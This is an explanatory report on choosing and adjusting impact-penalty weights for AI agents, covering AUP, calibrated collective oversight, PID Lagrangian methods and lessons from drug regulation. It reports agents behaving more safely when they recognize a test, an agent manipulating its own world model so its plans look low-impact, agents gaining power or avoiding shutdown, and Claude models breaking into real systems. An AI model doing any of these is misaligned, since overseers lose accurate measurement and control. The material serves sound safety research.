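The choice of baseline can matter more than the value of λ. Turner and colleagues changed one part of AUP at a time and tested each version in the five small worlds, with λ fixed at 0.67. "Yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline is the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
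| Baseline is a world where the agent never acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalizes only losses of ability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learns by trial and error, without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Changing λ would not fix the version in the second row. Under that version, the agent left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1. But in the pallet world, the penalty led the agent to block the pallet, and a higher λ would give it more reason to do so.

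Randomness in the environment can also shift the working range. Apart from the trouble that spawners caused in SafeLife, randomness makes impact harder to estimate. AUP counts gains and losses alike, so an error in either direction can add to the penalty for an action that changes almost nothing, while the penalty for doing nothing is still zero.

Suppose the impact of the robot with the vase comes from one auxiliary goal, and the robot's estimates vary randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The detour's true impact is 0.05, but its estimated impact averages about 0.09. The direct path's average stays at 0.5, because errors of this size almost never reverse the sign of such a large change. The working range for λ shrinks to between 0.24 and 10, which cuts the range ratio from 81 to about 41. Most of the loss is at the upper limit, so the robot stops working at a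 λ that would be fine in a more predictable room.

### Does a more capable agent need a higher λ?

A more capable agent finds better plans, and the effect on the working range depends on which plans improve. In the three-plan example, the lower limit is the extra reward from the harmful plan divided by its extra impact. With impacts of 1 for the reasonable plan and 10 for the harmful one, three agents might compare as follows:

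| Agent | Reward from reasonable plan | Reward from harmful plan | Working range of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.011 to 0.6 |
| Better at the harmful plan only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.044 to 0.6 |
| Better at both | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.011 to 0.9 |

The second agent needs a λ four times as high as the first agent's to stay safe. The third needs a λ no higher than the first agent's, because its harmless plan is now almost as rewarding as the harmful one.

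If rewards can't exceed 1, a designer can prepare for the second case. As long as the reasonable plan still earns 0.6, a harmful plan with an impact of at least 10 can't raise the lower limit above 0.044, so any λ between 0.044 and 0.6 works for all three agents. But if the more capable agent finds a way to do the same harm with less measured impact, there may be no λ that works.

In one direct comparison, from Turner and colleagues' small worlds, the more capable agent needed a lower λ. The planning agent, which had a perfect model of the world and looked nine steps ahead, left its off-switch alone at a λ of 0.67, while the trial-and-error agent needed a λ above 1 to do the same. But the off-switch world had no harmful plan that only a better planner would discover, so the comparison leaves out the main reason to expect capable agents to need a higher λ.

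Comparisons of language models show that a setting may not carry over from one model to another. For example, the defense that helped a DeepSeek model backfired on a Llama model. But these comparisons involve safeguards other than impact penalties, so they don't settle the question either.

### Replacing one version with another

Developers often replace a model with a newer version, which may need a different λ. Pharmacists face a similar problem when they replace a brand-name drug with a generic. For most drugs, the FDA requires a study in which volunteers take both products at different times. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two average blood exposures has to lie between 80% and 125%.

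The rules for narrow-window drugs are stricter. Jiang explains that each volunteer takes each product twice, which shows how much the drug level varies between doses of the same product in the same person. The less the brand-name drug varies, the narrower the limits. They are about 90% to 111% if it varies by 10%, and 95% to 105% if it varies by 5%. The generic also must not vary much more than the brand-name drug. Each tablet must contain 95% to 105% of the labeled amount, instead of 90% to 110%.

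A developer could run the old and new models several times on the same tasks, at the same λ, and compare both the average violation rate and how much it varies. If both versions caused harm in 4% of tasks, a test on separate sets of tasks would need about 2,600 tasks per version to keep the margin of error for the ratio of their harm rates between 80% and 125%, and about 11,700 to keep it between 90% and 111%. Using the same tasks for both versions would require fewer if both tended to cause harm on the same ones.

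Two generics can also each be close enough to the original drug but not to each other. Liu and colleagues call this "biocreep." They also describe a generic version of tacrolimus, a drug that prevents organ rejection. Studies after its approval suggested that it produced higher peak levels than the brand-name drug, and the FDA then stopped rating the two as equivalent.

Differences between versions of a model could add up. If each version caused 10% more violations than the one before, the fifth update would cause 61% more than the original. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one might miss this increase, but comparing every version with the one used to measure the working range would reveal it.

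### Copies are more alike than patients

Agents trained in the same way at the same λ can still behave differently. In SafeLife, AUP's results depended on which randomly generated levels an agent trained on. A working range measured on one agent may therefore not apply to the next.

Once training is over, however, a developer can copy the agent exactly, so testing one copy on a thousand tasks measures how every copy will do on tasks of that kind. Drug trials lack this advantage, because giving one patient a thousand doses would reveal a lot about that patient but little about anyone else. Copies may still act differently on the same task, since many models choose their outputs partly at random, but the developer can measure this variation by running the task repeatedly.

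Most of the remaining variation comes from the copies' tasks and environments. A designer should therefore test many kinds of task, just as a drug trial recruits many kinds of patient, and may need a different λ for some tasks. The copies share weaknesses, so if the designer misses a kind of task for which λ is too low, every copy given that task is likely to cause the same harm. A standard dose of phenytoin, by contrast, poisons only the patients who break it down slowly.

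## Can the penalty be adjusted while the agent works?

A designer can adjust λ as the agent works, raising it after the agent does harm and lowering it while the agent causes none. Doctors manage warfarin the same way, testing the patient's blood repeatedly and changing the dose when the result is off target. With feedback control, the designer doesn't have to predict the right λ for every task.

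Overman and Bayati developed calibrated collective oversight, a version of the impact penalty for agents that are already trained. It resembles AUP but replaces the auxiliary goals with a panel of evaluators and the fixed λ with one that changes after every action.

### The method step by step

The designer first chooses a target α for the average loss, a step size η and a starting value λ₀. The loss is a number from 0 (harmless) to 1. Each step then goes as follows:

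1. The agent lists some possible actions and gives each a utility score. One of them is a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to a person.
2. Several evaluators, which can be smaller models or simple automatic checks, score every action.
3. For each action, a program adds up how far the evaluators' scores differ from their scores for the baseline. This sum is the action's penalty.
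4. The agent takes the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty. The baseline wins any tie.
5. The program observes the loss and updates λ.

With qᵢ for the score from evaluator i, the two formulas are:

penalty(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(baseline)|

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

As in AUP, the penalty counts differences in both directions, so an action that the evaluators score higher than the baseline is also penalized. The method doesn't need AUP's scale term, because λ adjusts to the scale of the scores. If every evaluator's scores doubled, the penalties would double and λ would settle at about half its former value.

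With a target of 5% and η = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions cancel the increase from one harmful action, so λ stays level only if one action in 20 does harm.

Suppose the robot with the vase repeats its task under these settings, with λ starting at 0 and the same rewards and impacts as before. It breaks the first three vases, which raises λ to 0.285. Because the robot prefers the detour when λ is above 0.22, it spares the next 13 vases while λ falls, then breaks another. From then on, it breaks one vase in every 20. It has broken eight vases after 100 tasks, but would have broken none with λ fixed at 1.

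The method therefore treats α as a rate to reach, not just a limit, and keeps lowering λ until harm returns. If α is zero, λ never falls. The robot would break three vases, reach λ = 0.3 and take the detour from then on. But an agent with more varied tasks might keep causing new kinds of harm, each of which would raise λ permanently, until the agent did nothing.

λ can also fall too far. After a long harmless stretch it could drop below zero, and the agent would then gain points for departing from the baseline. The designer can prevent this by not letting λ go below zero.

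### Why a high enough λ stops the harm

The update rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), where λ mostly has the opposite sign. The rule works only if the agent is "eventually safe", meaning there is some value of λ and some number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or above that value for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is no more than the target. K can be greater than 1 because, as Lekeufack and colleagues note, even the most cautious robot may be unable to change course in a single step.

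Overman and Bayati prove that their method meets this condition with K = 1, provided that the baseline never causes any loss. The baseline's penalty is zero, because the evaluators compare it with itself, so its total doesn't depend on λ. Another action a beats it only if:

λ < (utility(a) − utility(baseline)) / penalty(a)

Let λ̄ be the largest value of the right-hand side across every action in every situation, or zero if none is positive. When λ is at or above λ̄, the agent always takes the baseline action. λ̄ is finite if there are finitely many situations and actions and every action except the baseline has a positive penalty. For the robot, the right-hand side is 2 for the direct path and 18 for the detour, so λ̄ is 18, which is also the upper limit of the robot's working range. The proof therefore shows that λ can always make the agent safe by making it idle, but not that the agent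 can be both safe and useful.

The proof also requires every departure from the baseline to change at least one evaluator's score. If a harmful action gets exactly the same scores as the baseline, its penalty is zero and no λ discourages it. If the scores differ only slightly, λ has to be very high. Overman and Bayati show that no harmful action can beat the baseline once λ reaches B/κ, where B is the most utility that any action can gain over the baseline and κ is the smallest penalty of any harmful action.

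If an action can gain at most 5 points of utility and the minimum penalty for a harmful action, κ, is 10, a λ of 0.5 is enough. Errors in the evaluators' scores can reduce κ by up to twice their total size, so errors that total 4 could cut it from 10 to 2 and raise the necessary λ to 2.5. If the errors totaled 5, κ could fall to zero, and no λ would be guaranteed to be enough.

### How much harm does the guarantee allow?

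If the first step is number 0 and the latest is number t, there have been t + 1 steps. Adding up all the updates gives:

current λ = λ₀ + η × (total loss − α(t + 1))

λ can never rise above λ̄ + η. At or above λ̄, the agent takes the baseline action and causes no loss, so λ doesn't rise. Below λ̄, a single step can raise it by at most η. Substituting this maximum and rearranging gives the guarantee:

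average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

If λ₀ is no higher than λ̄ + η, this holds whatever situations the agent meets, even if an adversary chooses them.

Over a short run, the guarantee can be far weaker than the target. If λ̄ = 0.8, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the extra term over 100 steps is (8 + 1)/100, or 9 percentage points, so a target of 5% comes with a guarantee of only 14%. Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee improves to 5.9%.

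The actual harm can come close to this limit. Overman and Bayati describe an agent that always faces the same two choices, a harmful action and the baseline. If the agent prefers the harmful action whenever λ is below 0.8, it takes that action nine times in a row before λ rises enough to stop it. With the settings above, it takes the harmful action 13 times in 100 steps.

Starting at λ₀ = λ̄ shrinks the extra term to one percentage point, which gives a guarantee of 6%, but the agent does less useful work. λ falls by at most 0.005 per step, so after 100 steps it is still at least 0.3. An agent that could have worked safely at 0.2 would be too cautious for the whole run.

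A larger η also tightens the guarantee. With η = 1 and λ starting at zero, the guarantee is 6.8% over 100 steps. But one harmful action then raises λ by 0.95, which is enough to move it from zero past λ̄, so the agent may alternate between acting carelessly and doing nothing.

Designers usually don't know λ̄, and it may be much higher than 0.8. Suppose the agent and the evaluators score actions in whole numbers from 0 to 10. An action could then score 10 points above the baseline on utility but have a penalty of only 1, so λ̄ would be at least 10. With λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the extra term over 100 steps would exceed 100 percentage points, so the guarantee would be useless.

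### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that Mujtaba and colleagues also used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of about five choices at each step. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the choices for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and loyalty. The baseline was the choice with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss was the number of violations above that minimum.

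λ started at 0 with η = 0.1. The table gives averages over 10 runs of 100 steps each.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

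In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much as the agent without a penalty and committed 41% fewer violations. In *Pendragon Rising*, the three targets reduced the agent's reward by 21% to 27%. Rewards varied considerably from run to run, so the small gain from 35.0 to 39.5 in the first game may be due to chance.

Violations slightly exceeded the 5% target in both games. Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few for the extra term in the guarantee to shrink enough. Stricter targets led to a higher λ, as they should. In the first game, its peak averaged 0.82 for the 5% target and 0.49 for the 15% target. In a separate experiment on software tasks, the rate of harm stayed within four percentage points of each target.

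The feedback in these games was much better than most designers could expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rated the choices and counted the violations, and λ changed immediately after each step. The violation counts also determined the baseline, so the harmful choices were known before the system acted. A designer with that information could forbid those choices. The results show that the method can hold violations near a target when the feedback is good, but the games didn't test it on harms that become apparent only after the agent acts.

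### When conditions change

A fixed λ can be too low in dangerous conditions and too high in safe ones. Overman and Bayati compared a fixed λ with an adjustable one on a grid inhabited by eight species whose populations rise and fall over a 50-step cycle. The agent has to walk to a goal without harming them. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent did harm in 22.5% of steps and earned a reward of 62. With an adjustable λ and a target harm rate of 22.5%, it did harm in 22.9% of steps and earned a reward of 70.

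They also ran both agents for 70 steps from the same starting conditions in each season:

| Season | λ | Total harm | Longest wait (steps) | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, many animals | Fixed | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer, many animals | Adjustable | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter, few animals | Fixed | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter, few animals | Adjustable | 55 | 12 | 36 |

In winter, the agent with the adjustable λ explored almost twice as many cells as the agent with the fixed λ and did nearly three times as much harm. Overman and Bayati consider this the correct tradeoff, because each cell contains fewer animals then and the agent gains more by exploring. But a designer who cares equally about every animal might prefer the fixed λ in winter, since a lower density of animals is not in itself a reason to accept more harm.

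### Learning λ during training

Researchers have long used a similar rule to train agents. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average harm below a limit. Lagrangian methods turn this limit into a penalty and learn λ along with the agent's behavior. After each round of training:

new λ = max(0, λ + K(harm − limit))

K sets how fast λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation" that rises when harm exceeds the limit and can fall when the agent is cautious enough.

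In calibrated collective oversight, a new λ affects the agent's next choice. During training, the agent needs time to learn from the new λ, and this delay can make harm swing above and below the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that λ in effect adds up past violations of the limit, so it keeps rising while harm is too high, even if harm is falling quickly. λ is at its peak when harm reaches the limit, so harm continues to fall. λ then drops while harm is below the limit, and by the time harm returns to the limit, λ is too low to keep it there.

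In an invented example of the cycle, the limit is 20 violations per round and K is 0.05. Violations change each round by 20 × (1 − λ), so they hold steady when λ is 1, fall when it is higher and rise when it is lower.

| Round | λ | Violations | Violations with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 10 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 20 | 23 |
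| 5 | 0.5 | 30 | 22 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 30 | 20 |

Under the ordinary rule, the agent returns to where it started after six rounds, and the cycle repeats. The last column shows the result of also temporarily adding 0.025 to λ for each violation over the limit in the latest round, or subtracting 0.025 for each violation under it. This proportional term disappears as soon as harm is back at the limit, so the swings die down.

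Stooke and colleagues borrowed this remedy from engineering, where PID controllers regulate many kinds of machines. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. The integral term is the running total in the ordinary rule, and the derivative term raises λ when harm is increasing, even if it is still below the limit:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest increase in harm)

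They tested the remedy on simulated robots that have to reach a goal without touching hazards. Under the ordinary rule, harm oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. Adding a proportional term damped the swings, and the robots still earned high rewards. A much larger K_I also removed the swings, but the robots earned less because λ jumped between extremes.

Stooke and colleagues also addressed λ's lack of a natural unit. They continually rescaled the penalty so that, at λ = 1, it influenced the agent's learning as strongly as the reward did. Training then went almost the same way whether they multiplied or divided the rewards by 10.

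Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, propose a rule that estimates how much other influences, such as the agent's own learning, are pushing harm up or down, and changes λ to cancel the effect. The rule also starts with a limit equal to the agent's current level of harm and gradually tightens it. In one simulated driving task, agents trained with a common learning algorithm exceeded the real limit 64% of the time with the ordinary rule, 49% with PID and 34% with the new rule. With a different algorithm on the same task, the figures were 75%, 73% and 71%.

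Even the best of these rules left agents over the limit for much of their training, which is tolerable in a simulator but not where the harm is real. Once trained, the agents exceeded the limit less often. In a simulated swimming task, violations fell from 38% under PID to 12% under the new rule for one algorithm, and from 28% to 14% for another.

Other tests have been less favorable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the ordinary rule, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) reports that, in a task with several harm limits, PID kept harm stable near the limits only within a narrow range of settings.

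With these methods, designers choose a harm limit instead of λ. The limit is easier to interpret, but the methods add new settings that can also be wrong. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, a high starting λ or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a low one can lead to violations of the limit. Designers may still need several trials to find settings that work.

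### Tasks for which λ should keep moving

λ doesn't always settle. For the earlier task of dividing time between two regions, which no fixed weighting solves, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose training one agent to act well at many values of λ, then updating λ while it works. When the agent neglects a region, the weight on that region rises until the agent goes back. They proved that the agent meets its requirements in the long run and earns close to the maximum reward, though stopping the updates and keeping the last weights might not work.

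Alternating between extremes is useful for an agent that patrols two regions, but not for one that can cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example with no working range, the agent was idle at any λ above 0.67 and chose the catastrophe at any λ below it. With a target of 5%, feedback would hold λ near 0.67, and the agent would meet the target exactly by causing a catastrophe in one step out of 20 and doing nothing in the rest.

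### What the feedback has to include

Overman and Bayati's guarantee assumes that the program observes the exact loss after every action. They acknowledge that in practice, reports of harm may be rare or may come from a judge that makes mistakes. Late reports weaken the guarantee less over longer runs. A delay of up to 10 steps weakens it by 10 percentage points over 100 steps but by 1 point over 1,000.

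Random errors in the reports also tend to average out, but consistent errors do not. If a monitor misses half of all harmful actions, λ responds only to the other half, and the true rate of harm can settle at twice the target.

A blood test can show a doctor that a warfarin dose is too high before the patient bleeds, and a designer can look for a similar early warning. Lekeufack and colleagues used video of real pedestrians to simulate a robot that had to cross a busy area. λ set how strongly the robot avoided people. It rose when the robot came within two meters of someone, so it could rise before a collision.

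The step size η still had to be large enough. At η = 50, λ rose too slowly and the robot hit someone. At 100, 500 and 1,000, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A robot with λ fixed at zero took 9 seconds but hit someone, and one with a fixed, very cautious setting never arrived. Even the successful robots came within 1.3 meters of a pedestrian, because the two-meter target applied only to the average distance.

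The method also needs a baseline action that causes no loss, which Overman and Bayati say can be hard to specify. If the baseline is harmful, like letting go of a car's steering wheel, each crash raises λ and makes the agent more likely to let go the next time.

Overman and Bayati say that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside monitoring of individual actions. λ rises only after a loss, which is too late if the first loss is a catastrophe. A very low target doesn't solve this. With a target of one catastrophe per million steps and a start at λ̄, the guarantee still allows one catastrophe at any time. Starting at λ̄ + η rules out a catastrophe for nearly a million steps, but only because λ takes a million steps to fall back to λ̄, and until then the agent takes only the baseline action.

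## Can a range found in tests be trusted in real use?

If the first harm could be a catastrophe, a designer can't use feedback to tune λ during use and has to rely on a value that passed its tests. Such a value may still fail, for five main reasons. Drugs share some of these problems, and drug regulators have ways of dealing with them.

### Harm too rare for the tests

Suppose an agent completes n test runs without doing any harm. If its true rate of harm is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make the result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives:

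highest plausible rate ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test runs without doing harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful runs is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 harmless runs, the agent could therefore still do harm in up to one run in 1,000. If people then use it for a million runs a day, up to 1,000 of those could be harmful. To lower that limit to one a day, the designer would need 3 million harmless test runs at the chosen penalty weight λ.

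An agent that does harm once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 test runs without doing any. If it then ran a million times a day in real use, it would do harm about 100 times a day.

The rule also assumes that each run is independent evidence. If a designer tests 30 kinds of task 100 times each, but harm depends mainly on the kind of task, the 3,000 runs effectively give only 30 independent results. The agent could then be harmful on up to about 10% of the kinds of task it meets in use.

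Drug developers face the same limit. The diabetes drug troglitazone went on sale in the United States in 1997, after trials in which 2,510 patients took it and none had liver failure. By the 3/n rule, those trials could not exclude a liver failure rate of one in 840. More than a million people later took the drug. Doctors reported 94 cases of liver failure, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2000.

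Drug regulators accept that trials will miss harms like this one, so they collect reports of adverse effects after approval and can restrict or withdraw a drug. Designers of agents could similarly record what the agents do, have people or other programs review a sample of the records, and give users an easy way to report damage. A designer who found a problem could raise λ in every copy at once, whereas a drug regulator has to reach thousands of doctors and pharmacies.

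An agent that runs a million times a day can do a lot of damage before anyone reads the first report of harm. A gradual release would limit the damage. At 10,000 runs a day, an agent that fails once in every 1,000 runs would do harm about ten times on the first day, which is enough for the designer to notice if reviewers catch most failures.

Reviewers can also look for warning signs that are more common than the harm. In the troglitazone trials, 1.9% of patients on the drug had a liver enzyme at more than three times the normal limit, compared with 0.6% on a placebo. For an agent, a similar sign might be trying to delete a file and being blocked by the system's permissions. If blocked attempts are 20 times as common as successful deletions, the designer needs only a twentieth as many runs to find one.

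Surveillance is a good way to handle harms that people can survive and repair, but like feedback control of λ, it can't make up for missing evidence about catastrophes.

### From the simulator to the world

Drug researchers have a rule for converting an animal dose into a human one, which they can check against drugs people have already taken. Nobody has a similar rule for converting a λ that works in a simulator into one that works in real use.

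A simulator has one advantage over a mouse, because designers can improve it. For a coding agent, they can copy the real files and programs almost exactly, so the gap between tests and real use may be much smaller than the gap between mice and people. But they can't copy the people who will use the agent or the other companies' systems it will reach.

A safety factor covers some of the difference between tests and real use. In the three-plan example, if the simulator gives the harmful plan a reward of 0.7 instead of 1.0, the lower limit appears to be 0.011 when it is really 0.044. A designer who multiplies the simulated limit by 10 starts at 0.11, which is inside the real range of 0.044 to 0.6.

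No factor helps if the simulator leaves out the harmful plan. If a catastrophe with an impact of only 1.5 is also possible in the real world, the real working range is empty, and no test in the simulator would have shown this. Similarly, animal tests missed the harm from fialuridine because the animals lacked the transport protein through which the drug harmed people.

Tests are sometimes not isolated from the real world. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems because a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

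Even with a perfect simulator, a designer can misjudge the violation rate if the mixture of tasks in the test differs from the mixture in real use. Suppose an agent does harm in 40% of difficult tasks and 1% of easy ones. If 5% of the test tasks are difficult, the violation rate is about 3%. If 30% of the tasks in real use are difficult, it is nearly 13% at the same λ. The designer can correct for this by recording the rate for each kind of task and reweighting the average once the real mixture is known, but only for the kinds of task that were in the test.

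Lindner and colleagues suggest testing in a series of environments that are increasingly like the real one. Their example is an AI that trades financial assets. Its designers could run it on historical prices, then give it extreme inputs to see how it copes with unfamiliar conditions. But historical prices don't react to what the AI buys and sells, so this test can't measure the AI's own effect on the market.

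### Agents that recognize a test

A drug acts the same way in a trial as in ordinary use, but patients may behave differently. Those who know they are taking a new drug may report feeling better because they expect to. Researchers deal with this by giving some patients a placebo and not telling anyone who got which.

An agent that can tell a test from real use could be more careful in the test. The invented agent causes harm in 10% of tasks at λ = 0.3. If it recognizes 60% of its tests and does no harm in those, its measured rate is 4%. A designer with a harm limit of 5% would accept this setting, although the true rate is twice the limit. If the agent recognizes every test, the measured rate is zero at any λ.

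*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such cues by giving 35 open-weight language models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those with a sentence saying that a grader would assess the answer. A developer that allowed at most 15% compliance would therefore have passed the average model in a test that mentioned grading and failed it in one that didn't.

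But compliance also fell, to 12.2%, when the sentence described the situation as real, so the expectation of being tested doesn't fully explain the models' behavior. These were also chat models answering harmful requests, and the size of the effect may differ for agents under an impact penalty. The error could even go the other way, because an agent that believes a test isn't real may be less careful there than in real use.

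The obvious remedy is to make tests that agents can't distinguish from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute checks whether its tests meet this standard. Its researchers took tasks that the institute's staff had given to a coding agent and ran summarized versions of them in a test environment. Because the tasks are real and the environment is artificial, the researchers can find out whether agents recognize a test by its task or by its environment.

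Realistic tests work less well for the tasks that matter most. According to the case study, many serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a model given such work could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the environment. O'Brien's recommendations in *Evaluation Awareness* include stronger safeguards after release. Surveillance helps because it measures behavior in real use, where the model has no test to recognize.

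### When the penalty measures the wrong thing

So far, the designer's problem has been not knowing where the working range is. But if the penalty measures impact badly, there may be no right value of λ.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant, with a reward for production and a penalty for each ton of waste. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reaction earns a reward of 1.0 and releases 1 ton of poison, and another earns 0.9 and releases 3 tons of harmless oxygen. The first reaction earns more and has less measured impact, so no value of λ makes the AI choose the harmless one. It runs the poisonous reaction when λ is below 1 and shuts the plant down when λ is above 1.

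The choice of baseline can have the same result. AUP compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, which stops an agent from putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. But undoing an action's effects is sometimes useful. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, so it should close the door.

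Under AUP, the agent has no reason to close the door. Suppose the shopping is worth 1, closing the door takes time worth 0.01, and breaking the vase has an impact of 0.5. Opening the door incurs a penalty of 0.5λ, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing. Closing the door incurs another 0.5λ, because saving the vase also changes what would happen if the agent did nothing.

| Plan | Total |
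|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 |
| Shop and leave the door open | 1 − 0.5λ |
| Shop and close the door | 0.99 − λ |

The last plan scores lower than the second at every λ. The agent leaves the door open when λ is below 2 and stays home when λ is above 2. Penalizing only losses would not help, because closing the door would still take time and gain nothing.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests going back to the baseline in which the agent never acted, and using the task reward to protect the results the designer wants. The agent would close the door and leave the rescued vase alone, because an intact vase would earn a reward. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to protect the result might lead the agent to ignore side effects that come with that result. Some tasks have no clear end point to reward. And an agent that keeps earning rewards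 after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Delayed effects are another source of error, because a penalty based on projected futures covers only a limited number of steps. If the projection runs for 9 steps and a leak does its damage after 20, the measured impact is zero, so no value of λ will penalize the leak. A longer projection causes a different problem, because AUP assumes that the agent does nothing after its first move. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent considering a jump can't include its landing in the projection. A safe jump may therefore look like a fall.

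An agent that predicts very well may expect a large impact from everything it does, because almost any action changes the weather eventually. Lindner and colleagues note that the agent then stays idle unless the penalty weight λ is small, and a small λ may not prevent real harm. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of two exact futures, because small random disturbances would then mostly average out.

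The agent also calculates the penalty from its own model of the world. Naiff and Goel warn that as the agent learns more, its idea of impact may drift from what people mean by the word. They add that the agent has an incentive to alter its model so that its plans appear to have little impact. A λ that was right in testing could then be wrong a month later, even if the task hasn't changed.

### Should the penalty target the agent's own power?

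In 2020, Turner proposed a version of AUP for very capable agents, worried that such an agent could gain power without affecting its auxiliary goals. For example, if the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, the agent could build a machine that keeps the agent's chance of survival at the old level whenever the agent pursues that goal. The agent could then gain any amount of power in other ways while its measured impact stayed at zero.

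Turner's solution was to replace the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. An agent seeks power because it helps with the task, so penalizing the agent for becoming better able to do the task should remove the motive. This version of the penalty ignores losses of ability and the immediate reward for finishing. In the small world with the off-switch, the agent left the switch alone at any λ above 0.125, whereas the earlier trial-and-error agent needed a λ above 1 to do so.

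Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, objected that the penalty now directly opposes the reward. She expected the agent to either do nothing or simply maximize its reward, depending on λ, which would leave no range of λ that works. The penalty also misses harm that gives the agent no power. Krakovna's example is an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escaped and caused a pandemic, the AI would incur no penalty because it would be no better at designing viruses, but it would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, since they would improve that ability.

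Limiting how well an AI can pursue its own goal protects people's abilities only if it also keeps the AI's power low. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that it would unless the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing. Shah also found the idea of such a limit unclear. Turner had compared the agent with a factory manager who was allowed to make paperclips but not to increase production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or switch to better steel.

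Turner agreed that this penalty is unsuitable for problems like SafeLife, where the concern is damage, not power. Turner wanted to prevent takeovers by highly capable AI, reasoning that a method that can't prevent takeovers can't prevent both takeovers and smaller side effects. Turner also accepted that the equations did not work as well as hoped, but still thought a better version might exist.

The virus example is a strong objection to using this penalty alone, because no λ can discourage a harm that the penalty doesn't count. Whether the penalty would prevent takeovers is a separate question, and one small world with an off-switch is little evidence. Krakovna proposed a more useful test, in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, put it there and also take over the world, or do nothing. The penalty passes if some λ leads the agent to choose the first option. This is the same as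 the three-plan example, except that the agent would have to calculate the impacts itself.

A penalty can be useful even if it misses some harms. AUP can keep an agent from breaking a vase in its path, though it can't get the agent to close a door, and designers can use other safeguards for the harms it misses. Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for advice. The AI in the chemical plant could then ask which kinds of waste matter, and the designer could use that information to correct the penalty instead of trying another λ.

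### Many agents with small impacts

A dose of antibiotics that is safe for each patient can still do harm when millions of people take it, because widespread use favors bacteria that resist the drug. Armstrong and Levinstein raise the same concern about AIs, which could have a large combined impact even if each has a small one.

In the simplest case, separate harms add up. The invented agent from earlier causes harm in 0.2% of tasks at λ = 10, or 2,000 harms in a million tasks. If people will accept no more than 100, the limit on the violation rate has to fall to 0.01%, and none of the five tested settings meets that limit. A higher λ might meet it, but at λ = 10 the agent already completes only 30% of its tasks.

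Other harms occur only when enough agents act together. Suppose a shared server fails if more than 900 agents use it at once, and 1,000 agents do. If any one of them had done nothing, the other 999 would still have overloaded the server. Each agent's impact compared with doing nothing is therefore zero, so no value of λ would make it wait. Copies of one agent are more likely to cause such failures because they tend to choose the same action at the same time.

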